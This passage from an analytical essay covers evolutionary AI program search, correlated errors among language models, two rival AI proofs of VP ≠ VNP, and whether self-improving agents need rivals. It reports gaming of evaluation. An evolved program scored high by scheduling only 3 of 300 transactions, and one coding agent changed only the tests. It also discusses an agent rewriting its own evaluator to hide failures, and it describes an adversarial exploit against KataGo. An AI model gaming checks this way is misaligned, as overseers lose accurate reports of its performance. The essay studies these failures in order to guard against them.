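On transaction scheduling, a system called AdaEvolve beat independent sampling by 2 per cent when Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted only complete schedules. It had originally appeared to score five times as high. The task was to order 300 transactions so that they finished quickly. AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled only 3 of them, which went undetected because the evaluator checked for repeated transactions but not for missing ones.

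The exploit was rare, but choosing the best of many runs made it hard to avoid. *Evolution or Illusion?* reports that two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced a program that used it. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one such program is 5 per cent in a single run and 40 per cent in ten. The highest-scoring program from all 40 runs used the exploit, so anyone who kept only the top result would have chosen it.

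Selection also spread the exploit within runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. Independent sampling can also produce such a program, but later samples don't build on it. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked that each answer was complete, and the audit found no exploits in 120 runs of either task.

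Selection can also reward luck. Suppose 50 programs each have a 50 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, and each is tested on 90 questions. The best score will average about 62 per cent, even though the programs are equally good. Gideoni and colleagues saw something similar when they searched for programs that use a language model to answer mathematics competition questions. The winning programs' accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on the following year's questions, while that of a simple program that asked the model several times and took the most common answer fell by only about 5 per cent. To reduce the problem at a reasonable cost, the researchers recommend testing every program briefly and then retesting the most promising ones on more questions.

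### Which edits help

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines what evolutionary systems do between the first program and the best one. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs of four systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but other types were more likely to improve a program's score. The odds of improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed the program's overall structure, 1.61 times as high for edits that made it more efficient, and 3.58 times as high for edits that brought in an outside software library. The last figure is the least reliable because it is based on only 104 edits, and human checks found that this was the only type the model did not label reliably.

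In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines that the system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. It usually restored them within about five rounds. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected because deleted lines accumulate during a run, and restoring a line can be a sensible way to undo a bad change. But the repetition also suggests that the systems use part of their search to retry lines they have already rejected.

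Much of the progress later in the runs on mathematical tasks was also possible without more evolution. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimization method, using 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, evolution finished with a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. Some of evolution's lead over sampling on that problem may therefore come from adjusting numbers. It might be fairer to compare evolution with independent sampling followed by tuning of the best few programs.

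### Is the best program enough?

A search can accumulate improvements without keeping a varied archive. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a method that keeps only the best program so far. In the version that did best, the model writes 512 edited copies of that program each round, and the highest-scoring copy replaces it if it scores at least as well. This beat repeatedly editing the original program on circle packing and on a mathematical problem named after Paul Erdős, but made no significant difference on a third problem. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several programs, choosing deliberately different ones, and running separate populations, but none of these helped significantly. They ran each method only three times, and they compared methods at equal numbers of programs, not equal numbers of tokens.

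*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) draws on much more data, with over 3.1 million proposals from 30 ways of organizing a search, tested using four language models on three mathematical problems. Its baseline also always edited the best program so far. Choosing parents from a larger group of top programs brought no significant gain for any combination of model and problem. The full version of OpenEvolve, a popular open-source system with an archive and several populations, ranked last.

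The highest-ranked method edited the best program 80 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen earlier program the rest of the time. The random choices improved results for two of the models on the Heilbronn problem but worsened them for some other combinations of model and problem. After correction for the number of methods tested, no method was significantly better than the baseline overall.

In other experiments, search did better when it kept more candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, scored about 10 percentage points higher when it did not always build on its best agent, although this result comes from single runs.

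In *ParEVO*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested an archive more directly, using a system that writes programs that run on many processor cores. They switched off the system's MAP-Elites archive, which kept programs of different lengths and structures, and measured how fast the resulting programs ran.

| Problem | With the archive | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| cco08p4 | 7.0 milliseconds | 9.3 milliseconds |
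| coci23c2p2 | 31.3 milliseconds | 35.0 milliseconds |
| coci11c1p3 | 25.3 milliseconds | 8.2 milliseconds |
| coci19c1p3 | no working program | no working program |

Programs found without the archive took 33 and 12 per cent longer on two problems but ran three times as fast on another. *ParEVO* concludes that removing the archive reliably traps the search at local optima, but these four results don't support so strong a claim.

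Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Self-Evolution for Algorithmic Code Optimization*, found a more consistent benefit from keeping written lessons about which changes had worked or failed. With 30 candidates per task, their full system scored 68.1 per cent on a measure of speed and memory use. The score fell to 63.1 without the lessons, to 63.8 without deliberately different starting plans, and to 64.7 without evolution. The lessons did not help when the system varied its starting plans but never revised its programs. Hu and colleagues matched the number of candidates, but the lessons make prompts longer, so the gain at equal cost is probably smaller.

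### Changing the problem

Sometimes all the methods stop at the same score because the problem, as stated, has no much better solution. In the uncertainty inequality, one of the nine problems in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521.

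The original version built the function from four standard curves. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All the methods they tested then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new version improved the result by 0.0039, while searching the original version had improved it by only about 0.0002.

Narrowing three other problems made every method do worse. For example, the best circle-packing score fell from about 2.636 to 2.514 when no circle could have a radius above 0.1. A restriction like this affects every attempt, however many a researcher pays for, as the restriction to carbon did in the search for a lamp filament.

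The starting program can restrict a search in a similar way. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, Beck and colleagues noticed that the usual starting program looked only at numbers below 250, although the best known sets contain far larger ones. They removed that program, told the model roughly what good sets look like, and switched to a different model. The score rose from 96 to 99 per cent of AlphaEvolve's, though some of the gain may have come from the new model.

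Restating the problem is therefore the most promising step when very different methods all stop at the same score. Building on earlier programs matters most when edits keep improving a program after fresh samples have stopped getting better, as on the Heilbronn problem. Keeping a variety of programs is most useful when the best one has stopped improving and a worse one could lead to a better one, but researchers can rarely tell in advance when that will happen.

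One way to deal with this is to start several kinds of search and drop the weaker ones. Gupta and colleagues simulated this from their recorded runs, with a budget equal to five full runs. Starting 12 searches and cutting them to five, then two, then one gave an average score of 85.75 per cent. Five runs of the baseline gave 84.35, and five runs of one randomly chosen method gave 82.49. The approach works because a search that is ahead halfway through usually finishes ahead, but scores after a tenth of a run predict the final order much less reliably. The approach can still drop the wrong search. With one small model on the Heilbronn problem, it scored 52 per cent, while five runs of the baseline scored 56.

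## Do many copies of one AI search independently?

A thousand programs sampled from one language model are all shaped by the same training. If that training leads the model to overlook an approach, drawing more samples may never produce it. How much this limits the search depends on how closely the quality of different attempts is correlated.

### What correlation costs

Suppose the quality of each attempt follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any two attempts have the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. The quality of attempt i is then

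Qᵢ = μ + σ√ρ Z + σ√(1 − ρ) Eᵢ,

where Z is one random draw that all the attempts share, and Eᵢ is a separate draw for each. All the draws come from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Z might stand for how well the model's training happens to suit the problem. Someone who keeps the best attempt gets the largest Eᵢ but can do nothing about Z, which averages zero. So the expected quality of the best of n attempts is

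μ + σ√(1 − ρ) m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. The table shows how far the best attempt exceeds the mean, in units of σ.

| Attempts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 1.03 |

Ten independent attempts gain 1.54σ, while a hundred attempts with a correlation of 0.75 gain only 1.25σ, slightly less than six independent ones would. It would take more than 500 such copies to match the ten. Copies may still be worth running if they cost little enough, but they don't protect against a low Z. With ρ at 0.75, the shared part lowers every attempt by at least 0.87σ about one time in six.

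The formula assumes that the evaluator can recognize the best attempt. It also understates the value of extra attempts when a few results are worth far more than the rest, as in Scherer's dart game.

### Similar answers and shared mistakes

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked language models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical lists. In 79 per cent of cases, the similarity between a model's answers to the same question averaged above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver.

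These similarities are not values of ρ, because two programs can be almost identical in meaning while one has a fatal bug, and two very different essays can be equally good. Shared mistakes are better evidence of whether a second model would catch what the first one missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes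 became more similar as models improved, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

Some of this agreement comes from the test questions rather than from training. Some wrong answers would tempt anyone, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to share an error. Accurate models make fewer careless mistakes, so these questions account for a larger share of their recorded errors. The studies also tested older models, and today's may differ from one another more or less than those did.

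Shared training data is a likely cause, because companies train their models on much the same public web pages, books and code, and sometimes on text generated by other companies' models. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. But those systems were much simpler than current language models, and outsiders can't easily run the same test on current models because their makers seldom publish the training data.

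Training methods can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. After a model learns to predict text, companies usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that raters tend to prefer text that seems familiar, even when it is no better. A model trained on those ratings will give the most typical answer too often.

### What a population solves and what its best member solves

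If a population of agents solves tasks that its best member can't, the agents are not just repeating one another. Yan, Hou and colleagues measured this in *The View from Nowhere* (2026), using populations of self-improving coding agents. Each run produced two new agents per generation for ten generations, with DeepSeek's language models unchanged throughout. The table shows the share of 60 tasks that the best agent solved and the share that at least one agent solved, averaged over two runs on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot. In the baseline, only the agents chosen as parents share their records, while the new method compares records from the whole population.

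| Benchmark | Method | Best agent | Whole population | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Baseline | 70.0% | 84.2% | 14.2 points |
| SWE-bench | New method | 75.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| Polyglot | Baseline | 85.6% | 100% | 14.4 points |
| Polyglot | New method | 99.4% | 100% | 0.6 points |

Part of the gap is luck, because the same agent can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. Yan and colleagues ran one of the baseline's final Polyglot agents five times. It averaged 92 per cent, solving 51 of the 60 tasks every time and the other nine a little less than half the time. Each task was solved in at least one run. If the agent's chance was the same on each of those nine, 20 exact copies would solve all 60 tasks between them, while the best copy would solve about 58 on average. Identical agents would therefore show a gap of more than 3 points. Weaker agents could show a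 larger gap if they solved more of the tasks only some of the time.

The failures in the same five runs were unevenly spread across tasks. The agent solved 85 per cent of tasks all five times, but if it had an independent 92 per cent chance on every task, that figure would have been only about 66 per cent. More attempts by this agent therefore help a great deal on a few tasks and hardly at all on the rest.

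Different agents made 17 attempts at one SWE-bench task. Six solved it, ten submitted an empty answer, and one changed only the tests. Giving agents more retries had not reliably prevented empty answers. By comparing the records, the system traced the empty answers to code that let an agent finish without checking whether it had produced anything, and it added that check.

The new method raised the best agent's score but barely changed what the population could solve on SWE-bench. About nine of the 60 tasks remained unsolved by any agent under either method. The language model's limits may explain this, although some of the tasks could also have faulty tests.

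### Can one laboratory make its attempts more different?

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes a language model choose less likely words more often. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), Max Peeperkorn and colleagues tested this on stories. Higher temperatures were associated with slightly more novelty, but more strongly with incoherence. Jiang and colleagues had already allowed a good deal of randomness and still found a lot of repetition.

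Changing the prompt can make a model's ideas more varied. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch asked GPT-4 for new products for college students. The prompt that produced the most variety told the model to list short titles, revise them to make them bolder and more different, and only then describe the products. It outperformed all the others they tried, including prompts that gave the model a persona, and lowered the average similarity between ideas to 0.255, close to the 0.243 for ideas from groups of students. The method works because the earlier ideas are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them. This makes the attempts coordinated rather than independent, which can improve a search if the model can distinguish real differences from superficial ones.

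Differently worded answers can share the same approach. "Time is a river" and "time is a stream that carries us" share few words but express the same idea. Programs can also differ only superficially. In the evolutionary runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, the best programs for mathematical tasks were typically a third longer than the starting program and had 70 per cent more numerical settings. An archive that compares text may classify two programs with different settings as distinct even if they search in the same way. Checking whether the programs fail on different problems is a better test.

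Using several companies' models should make failures less alike, but it can lower average quality. If a mixture of models reduces ρ from 0.75 to 0.5 for ten attempts, the best attempt is 1.09σ above the mean instead of 0.77σ, so the mixture helps only if it lowers the mean by less than 0.32σ. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) found a case where quality mattered more. Combining several answers from the best model beat combining answers from different models by 6.6 per cent on a test of instruction following. But those systems merged the answers into one, whereas a search with a reliable evaluator can discard the bad ones, so it can tolerate a weaker model that occasionally produces an excellent answer.

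A laboratory can also vary the search system around the model. On one programming-contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that the program OpenEvolve chose gained 1,606 rating points on hidden tests, while the one ShinkaEvolve chose lost 1,610 despite improving on the visible tests. The two systems evidently did not share that error, though one problem is little evidence of how often this happens.

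Training models on separate data addresses shared errors closer to their source, but it is expensive because each model needs its own training run. Datasets also overlap in content even when they share no documents, so two models trained on different chemistry textbooks would still learn the same chemistry.

Keeping copies apart takes far fewer resources. It stops one copy's early mistake from spreading to the rest, as in Zollman's model of scientists, but it can't remove a mistake they all started with. It also prevents copies from using each other's findings, which can lower their performance. In Yan and colleagues' system, agents improved with evidence from the whole population scored 98 to 100 per cent on Polyglot, while those improved without it scored 90 to 93 per cent. The best agents all descended from one early lineage, so the search had narrowed. This did little harm on 60 tasks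 with automatic tests, but it could do much more on a problem where the first promising lineage fails to produce a solution.

### Two proofs of the same theorem

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, giving a rare chance to compare how rival laboratories' models handle the same problem. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. To calculate either, one picks entries so that each row and each column supplies exactly one, multiplies them, and repeats this for every possible choice. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Computers can calculate determinants quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

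Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two results. For an n×n grid, Anthropic's model proved that the number of operations must be at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c and large n, and OpenAI's proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n. Anthropic's is the stronger of the two.

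The papers look very different. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes their routes as different and puts Anthropic's paper at 70 pages and OpenAI's at 30. Each paper comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's Lean version has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000. OpenAI's paper also covers calculations that approximate the permanent arbitrarily closely, but its Lean version does not.

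The underlying ideas seem closer than those figures suggest, and the proofs are probably best described as two versions of a related strategy. In Aaronson's early reading, both compress the calculation in some highly non-trivial way and end with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something guaranteed to differ from every item on a list. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and uses diagonalization for one. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the best-known human programme for attacking the problem. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

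The laboratories didn't work in complete isolation either. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results OpenAI had made public by 7 October, already lists a weaker lower bound relating the permanent to the determinant. 新智元 also notes that Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript. Neither fact shows that Anthropic's model took the decisive idea from OpenAI, but even if it didn't, both models could draw on the same decades of human research.

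The second proof adds little evidence that the theorem is true, because Lean had already verified the steps. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof also passed three separately built verifiers. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, and a separately written statement can help with that.

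Earlier, on 26 October, both companies announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), "other instances of the same models" reviewed its Lean proof. AI models also compared that proof with the printed one. A copy may misread a definition in the same way as the author, so another company's model would be a better reviewer for this step, and it would not need to find a whole new proof.

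Much of the second search for a proof of VP ≠ VNP was therefore probably duplicated effort, although it also produced the result about approximations and perhaps techniques useful elsewhere. Neither company has said how long its models worked on the problem, so outsiders can't weigh the effort against the benefit. According to OpenAI's records, it had its proof on 6 November. If so, publishing it immediately might have freed Anthropic's model to work on something else for the next 17 days.

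### How much independence do rivals supply?

Rival laboratories search more independently than copies of a single model run by one laboratory. They train their models separately and make their own decisions about what to attempt and when to give up. But their strongest models share many errors, and competition for credit led both companies to work on the same famous theorem, much as Dasgupta and Maskin's model would predict.

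A single laboratory could probably create as much variety in its proposals on purpose as competing laboratories do, and perhaps more. It could train models on different data, withhold a popular line of research from some of them, and assign them different problems, which rivals have little reason to arrange between themselves. There is little direct evidence on how well this would work with the strongest models. The laboratory would find it harder to reproduce a rival's freedom to continue a project that the laboratory's own leaders had judged worthless. For now it can also buy access to other companies' models, but that variety depends on those companies continuing to train them.

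## Would agents that can simulate and redesign themselves still need rivals?

A laboratory that pays to use other companies' models as a source of variety needs those companies to stay in business. A more capable AI agent might not need them if it could test designs accurately in its own simulations, understand its own workings well enough to rebuild itself, and create a version of itself that thinks differently whenever it wanted another opinion. Schumpeter expected calculation to make the entrepreneur superfluous, and such an agent might make competing firms superfluous too.

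### The case that rivals become redundant

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued much of this case in late 2008, in a long blog exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats natural selection and human intelligence as two ways of hitting small targets in a huge space of possible designs. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas programmers can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

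Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* attributes the difference to abstraction. Two observers who have watched evolution but have never seen an intelligent creature argue about what the first humans might achieve. The sceptic assumes that finding out how good a design is takes millions of tests. The believer answers that a brain can look at a few designs and infer how others would perform, so it can skip most of the search. The dialogue is a warning against using the record of a slow method to predict the speed of a new one, though Yudkowsky did not think it settled anything about AI.

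Simulation also lets an agent discover that a design is bad by using some computing time, instead of by building a $10 million prototype or bankrupting a company. A single agent could avoid duplicated work too, like the planner in the patent race, who would have funded three laboratories where competition attracted nine. And when one of its copies found an improvement, the others could install it at once, whereas a firm that imitates a rival has to guess which of the rival's routines made the difference.

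Self-redesign could then speed up the search for better designs. Yudkowsky pointed out that genes have rarely changed how natural selection works, and that people invented science without rebuilding their brains. He called an improver that stays the same while its products get better a "protected level". An AI that rewrote its own code would have no protected level, so each improvement could also make it better at finding further improvements.

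How far self-redesign can go depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose an agent's first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the agent can finish any number of them within two years. If each takes 20 per cent longer, because the easy improvements came first, the tenth takes about five years. Yudkowsky's *New report* (2013) introduces a paper that treats this as the key issue, which it calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment". In 2008 he had argued against expecting steeply rising difficulty, because natural selection produced human brains under roughly constant pressure without needing exponentially more time for each step. He admitted that this was reasoning by analogy. The *Hyperagents* experiments provide more direct evidence, though on a tiny scale. In them, the advantage of starting with an improved procedure had mostly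 disappeared after 200 rounds.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero. It started with no knowledge of Go and, by playing only against itself, became stronger within three days than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has exact rules, so AlphaGo Zero's practice games were real games of Go. An agent that designs aircraft or medicines has no guarantee that its simulations match reality.

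### Hanson's case for many contributors

Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) opens with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but that bursts of such improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history have greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

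Douglas Engelbart's research team was the nearest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to about a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart was right about a great deal, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because he thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

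Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. Leads tend to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later ones more likely. They tend to be smaller when competitors can learn about one another's work, share standards, or buy what they need from one another.

In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson argued that early humans kept their lead over chimpanzees because one species cannot pass its useful genes to another. People can imitate one another, which has limited how much the first innovator gains. He asked what would stop future innovations from spreading the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse is nothing like a bigger prefrontal cortex. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, while an AI could install an improvement to its own thinking that no human could use. Hanson still wanted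 to know why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs.

AI companies have so far stayed fairly close together, as Hanson's argument would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. But no company has an agent that can redesign itself completely, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if one did. Hanson's argument also explains why a small team needs many contributors, but it doesn't show that they have to be rivals. An agent with a million copies could look for thousands of small improvements by itself. It would have a harder time replacing users, who use tools in ways their makers never considered.

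Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells this dispute and follows a similar later one between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This slower growth would give rivals more time to copy a leader. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to the goal of building autonomous systems. They regard intelligence as social rather than autonomous, and say that pursuing this goal tends to concentrate decisions in a small engineering elite.

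### A simulator for Nelson's fighter

In Nelson's example, a $10 million prototype shows whether a design for a fighter is good, which has a probability of 0.4. A good design needs another $50 million and a poor one another $100 million. Suppose the Air Force now has a free simulator that is always right. It screens five designs and builds one prototype, choosing a good design if there is one. The chance that at least one of the five is good is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92, so the average cost in millions of dollars is

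10 + 0.92 × 50 + 0.08 × 100 ≈ 64.

Without the simulator, building two prototypes at once costs $88 million on average. The simulator is also faster than building four prototypes at once. But if the designers gave it only one design to screen, the average cost would go back up to $90 million. Designers with a perfect simulator therefore don't need to build prototypes in parallel, but they still need a variety of designs to screen.

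Real simulators can be wrong. Suppose the Air Force screens so many designs that some are practically certain to be good, but with probability e the simulator rests on a false assumption and every design it picks is poor. The Air Force discovers this only when it tests the prototype. With one simulator, it then has to develop the poor design, and the average cost is

60 + 50e.

Suppose it can instead turn to a second simulator, which another team built independently and which is equally likely to be wrong. If it uses the second only after the first one's prototype fails, the average cost is

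60 + 10e + 50e².

If it builds a prototype from each simulator at the same time, the average cost is

70 + 50e².

| Chance that a simulator is wrong | One simulator ($ million) | Second simulator only after a failure ($ million) | Two prototypes at once ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 61.5 | 70.5 |
| 20% | 70 | 64 | 72 |
| 50% | 85 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 102 |

The independent simulator saves money for any e below 0.8, before counting the cost of building it. Running both at once always costs more than using them one after the other, and the only benefit is finishing sooner. At an e of 0.2, the Air Force would pay $8 million to finish four months sooner. That is $2 million a month, twice the value Nelson assumed.

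Adding a copy of the first simulator would only raise the average cost, to 60 + 60e, because the copy would fail whenever the original did and waste a prototype. A second simulator is worth consulting only if it has more than a one-in-five chance of being right when the first has just been wrong. Very poor simulators can also be worse than none. If e is above 0.6 and the other designs still have their original odds, the Air Force should respond to a failure by picking one of them at random, since that has a 40 per cent chance of success.

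In these calculations, the second simulator need not belong to a rival. But a single agent would use its own estimate of e to decide whether to build one. Suppose the true figure is 30 per cent and the agent believes it is 2 per cent. A second simulator would save $7.5 million per aircraft project, but the agent expects it to save less than $1 million. If the simulator costs $3 million per project, the overconfident agent will turn it down, even though building it would save money overall.

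### Where the model has no data

Simulators are least reliable in situations unlike the ones their makers learned from. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a medical example in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests counted cases that doctors had already noticed as successful predictions.

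The developer needed a trial in real hospitals, but not a competitor to run it. A capable agent could likewise build prototypes, run clinical trials and sell a product in a few towns before selling it everywhere. It could also deliberately test the cases where its model's predictions were least certain. This answers most of the objection, because rivals would lose much of their value even though outside trials would keep theirs.

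The harder cases are those where the agent's model is confident and wrong, because the agent then has no reason to test them. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, also learned mostly by playing against itself. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker was otherwise bad at Go, but it won nearly all its games against KataGo by exploiting KataGo's misjudgment of large ring-shaped groups of stones. A strong amateur learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo still had this weakness after millions of games of self-play, even with a perfect simulator of the rules.

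KataGo's developers could have trained such an attacker themselves, and they later added positions of this kind to its training. So a single organization can create its own opponents, but it has to reward them for finding its mistakes rather than for playing the way it already thinks is best.

### Predicting other agents

A competitor or customer might change its behaviour in response to a prediction, whereas an aircraft does not respond to an engineer's predictions. If an agent publishes a prediction of whether a trader will buy or sell tomorrow, and the trader does the opposite, the prediction will be wrong however intelligent the agent is. The agent can avoid this by keeping the prediction secret, unless the trader can run the same calculation.

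Limited computing power is a more ordinary obstacle. Suppose a rival uses as much computing power as the agent has, and the agent can only find out what the rival will do by running a complete copy of it. If the agent uses half its computing power for this, it needs two days to simulate one day of the rival's behaviour, and by then the rival has already acted. An economy of many such agents would be even harder to simulate.

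The same difficulty affects self-redesign, because the agent has to judge a successor more capable than itself. If the agent could work out everything its successor would think of, it could have thought of those things itself. A contributor to the forum discussion *Would Marilyn vos Savant be proportionally more likely to destroy the world* argues that an intelligence probably cannot estimate the value of one a whole level above it, as humans are above chimpanzees.

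An agent can predict useful things about a more capable successor without predicting everything it will do, just as a beginner can be sure that a grandmaster will win a chess game without being able to predict a single move. The agent could measure the successor's results on tasks with answers it can check, prove some properties of its code, and give it more responsibility gradually. Without rivals, the agent would also have fewer equals to predict. But it can't replace every test of other agents with a calculation. It would still need to learn by dealing with them, which Hayek thought was part of the purpose of competition.

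### Rewriting the evaluator

In the program-evolving systems built so far, researchers usually keep the test that scores programs out of the agent's reach. An agent that could redesign all of itself could also change how it judges its own designs. Yudkowsky uses the lack of a protected level to explain an optimizer's speed, but it also implies that the optimizer has no fixed part that could detect when the rest goes wrong.

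Suppose an agent scores 90 on a test of 100 questions and decides that the ten it failed are badly written. It replaces them with ten it can answer, and now scores 100. If the original ten were bad, the test has improved. If they were fair, the agent has hidden ten of its weaknesses. The score rises either way, so the agent can't use it to tell which has happened.

Small risks of this kind add up. If each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of damaging the agent's judgment in a way it can't detect, the chance that its judgment survives 100 redesigns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An independent check that catches nine out of ten of these mistakes raises that chance to about 90 per cent.

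An agent that cares about its present goals has good reason to provide such a check. It could archive older evaluators, use them to score each new version, and investigate whenever their scores differ from the current evaluator's. It could also require a machine-checked proof before changing its most important parts. These precautions protect against new errors much better than against old ones, because if the original evaluator already measured the wrong thing, every archived copy will share that error and fail to detect it.

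Rivals started with different evaluators, so they might notice a flaw that the agent's own evaluator misses. But they aren't necessarily better judges. Firms that compete for the same customers can all learn to please them in the same harmful way, and competition then selects for that flaw. The agent would benefit most from a critic that judges by a different standard and that the agent can't rewrite, whether or not the critic is also a rival.

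### Dissent inside one organization

A sole decision-maker can also prevent people from trying an idea it dislikes. If one agent controls all the laboratories and money, the idea's supporters have no other backer, so they can't produce the results that might change the agent's mind.

The agent could try to avoid this by deliberately maintaining dissent. It might give 10 per cent of its research budget to units with different training and evaluators, and let them spend it without approval. Suppose solving a problem is worth $1 billion and the agent's preferred approach has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the dissenting units would find a solution in half of those cases, they are worth $100 million on average, which would justify substantial spending on projects that look foolish to the agent.

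Such an arrangement could do better than many real markets, where investors often share the same opinions. The dissenters could also publish everything, since they would have no product to protect from competitors. But they would keep their budget only as long as the agent wanted them to. For nearly four centuries, the Catholic Church had an official, popularly known as the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. In 1983 Pope John Paul II removed most of the office's adversarial role, and canonizations became much more frequent. He may have been right, but the change shows that an institution can remove its own critics.

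An agent could write a program that guarantees its dissenting units a budget and prevents the agent from changing the program. The agent would then have given some control to units that can act against its judgment, and an outside observer would see them as a lot like rivals.

### What AI researchers can do so far

Present AI systems are a long way from the agent in this argument. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would match a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen this method. Each could use 3,000 hours on specialized processors, and had to come up with its own ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results.

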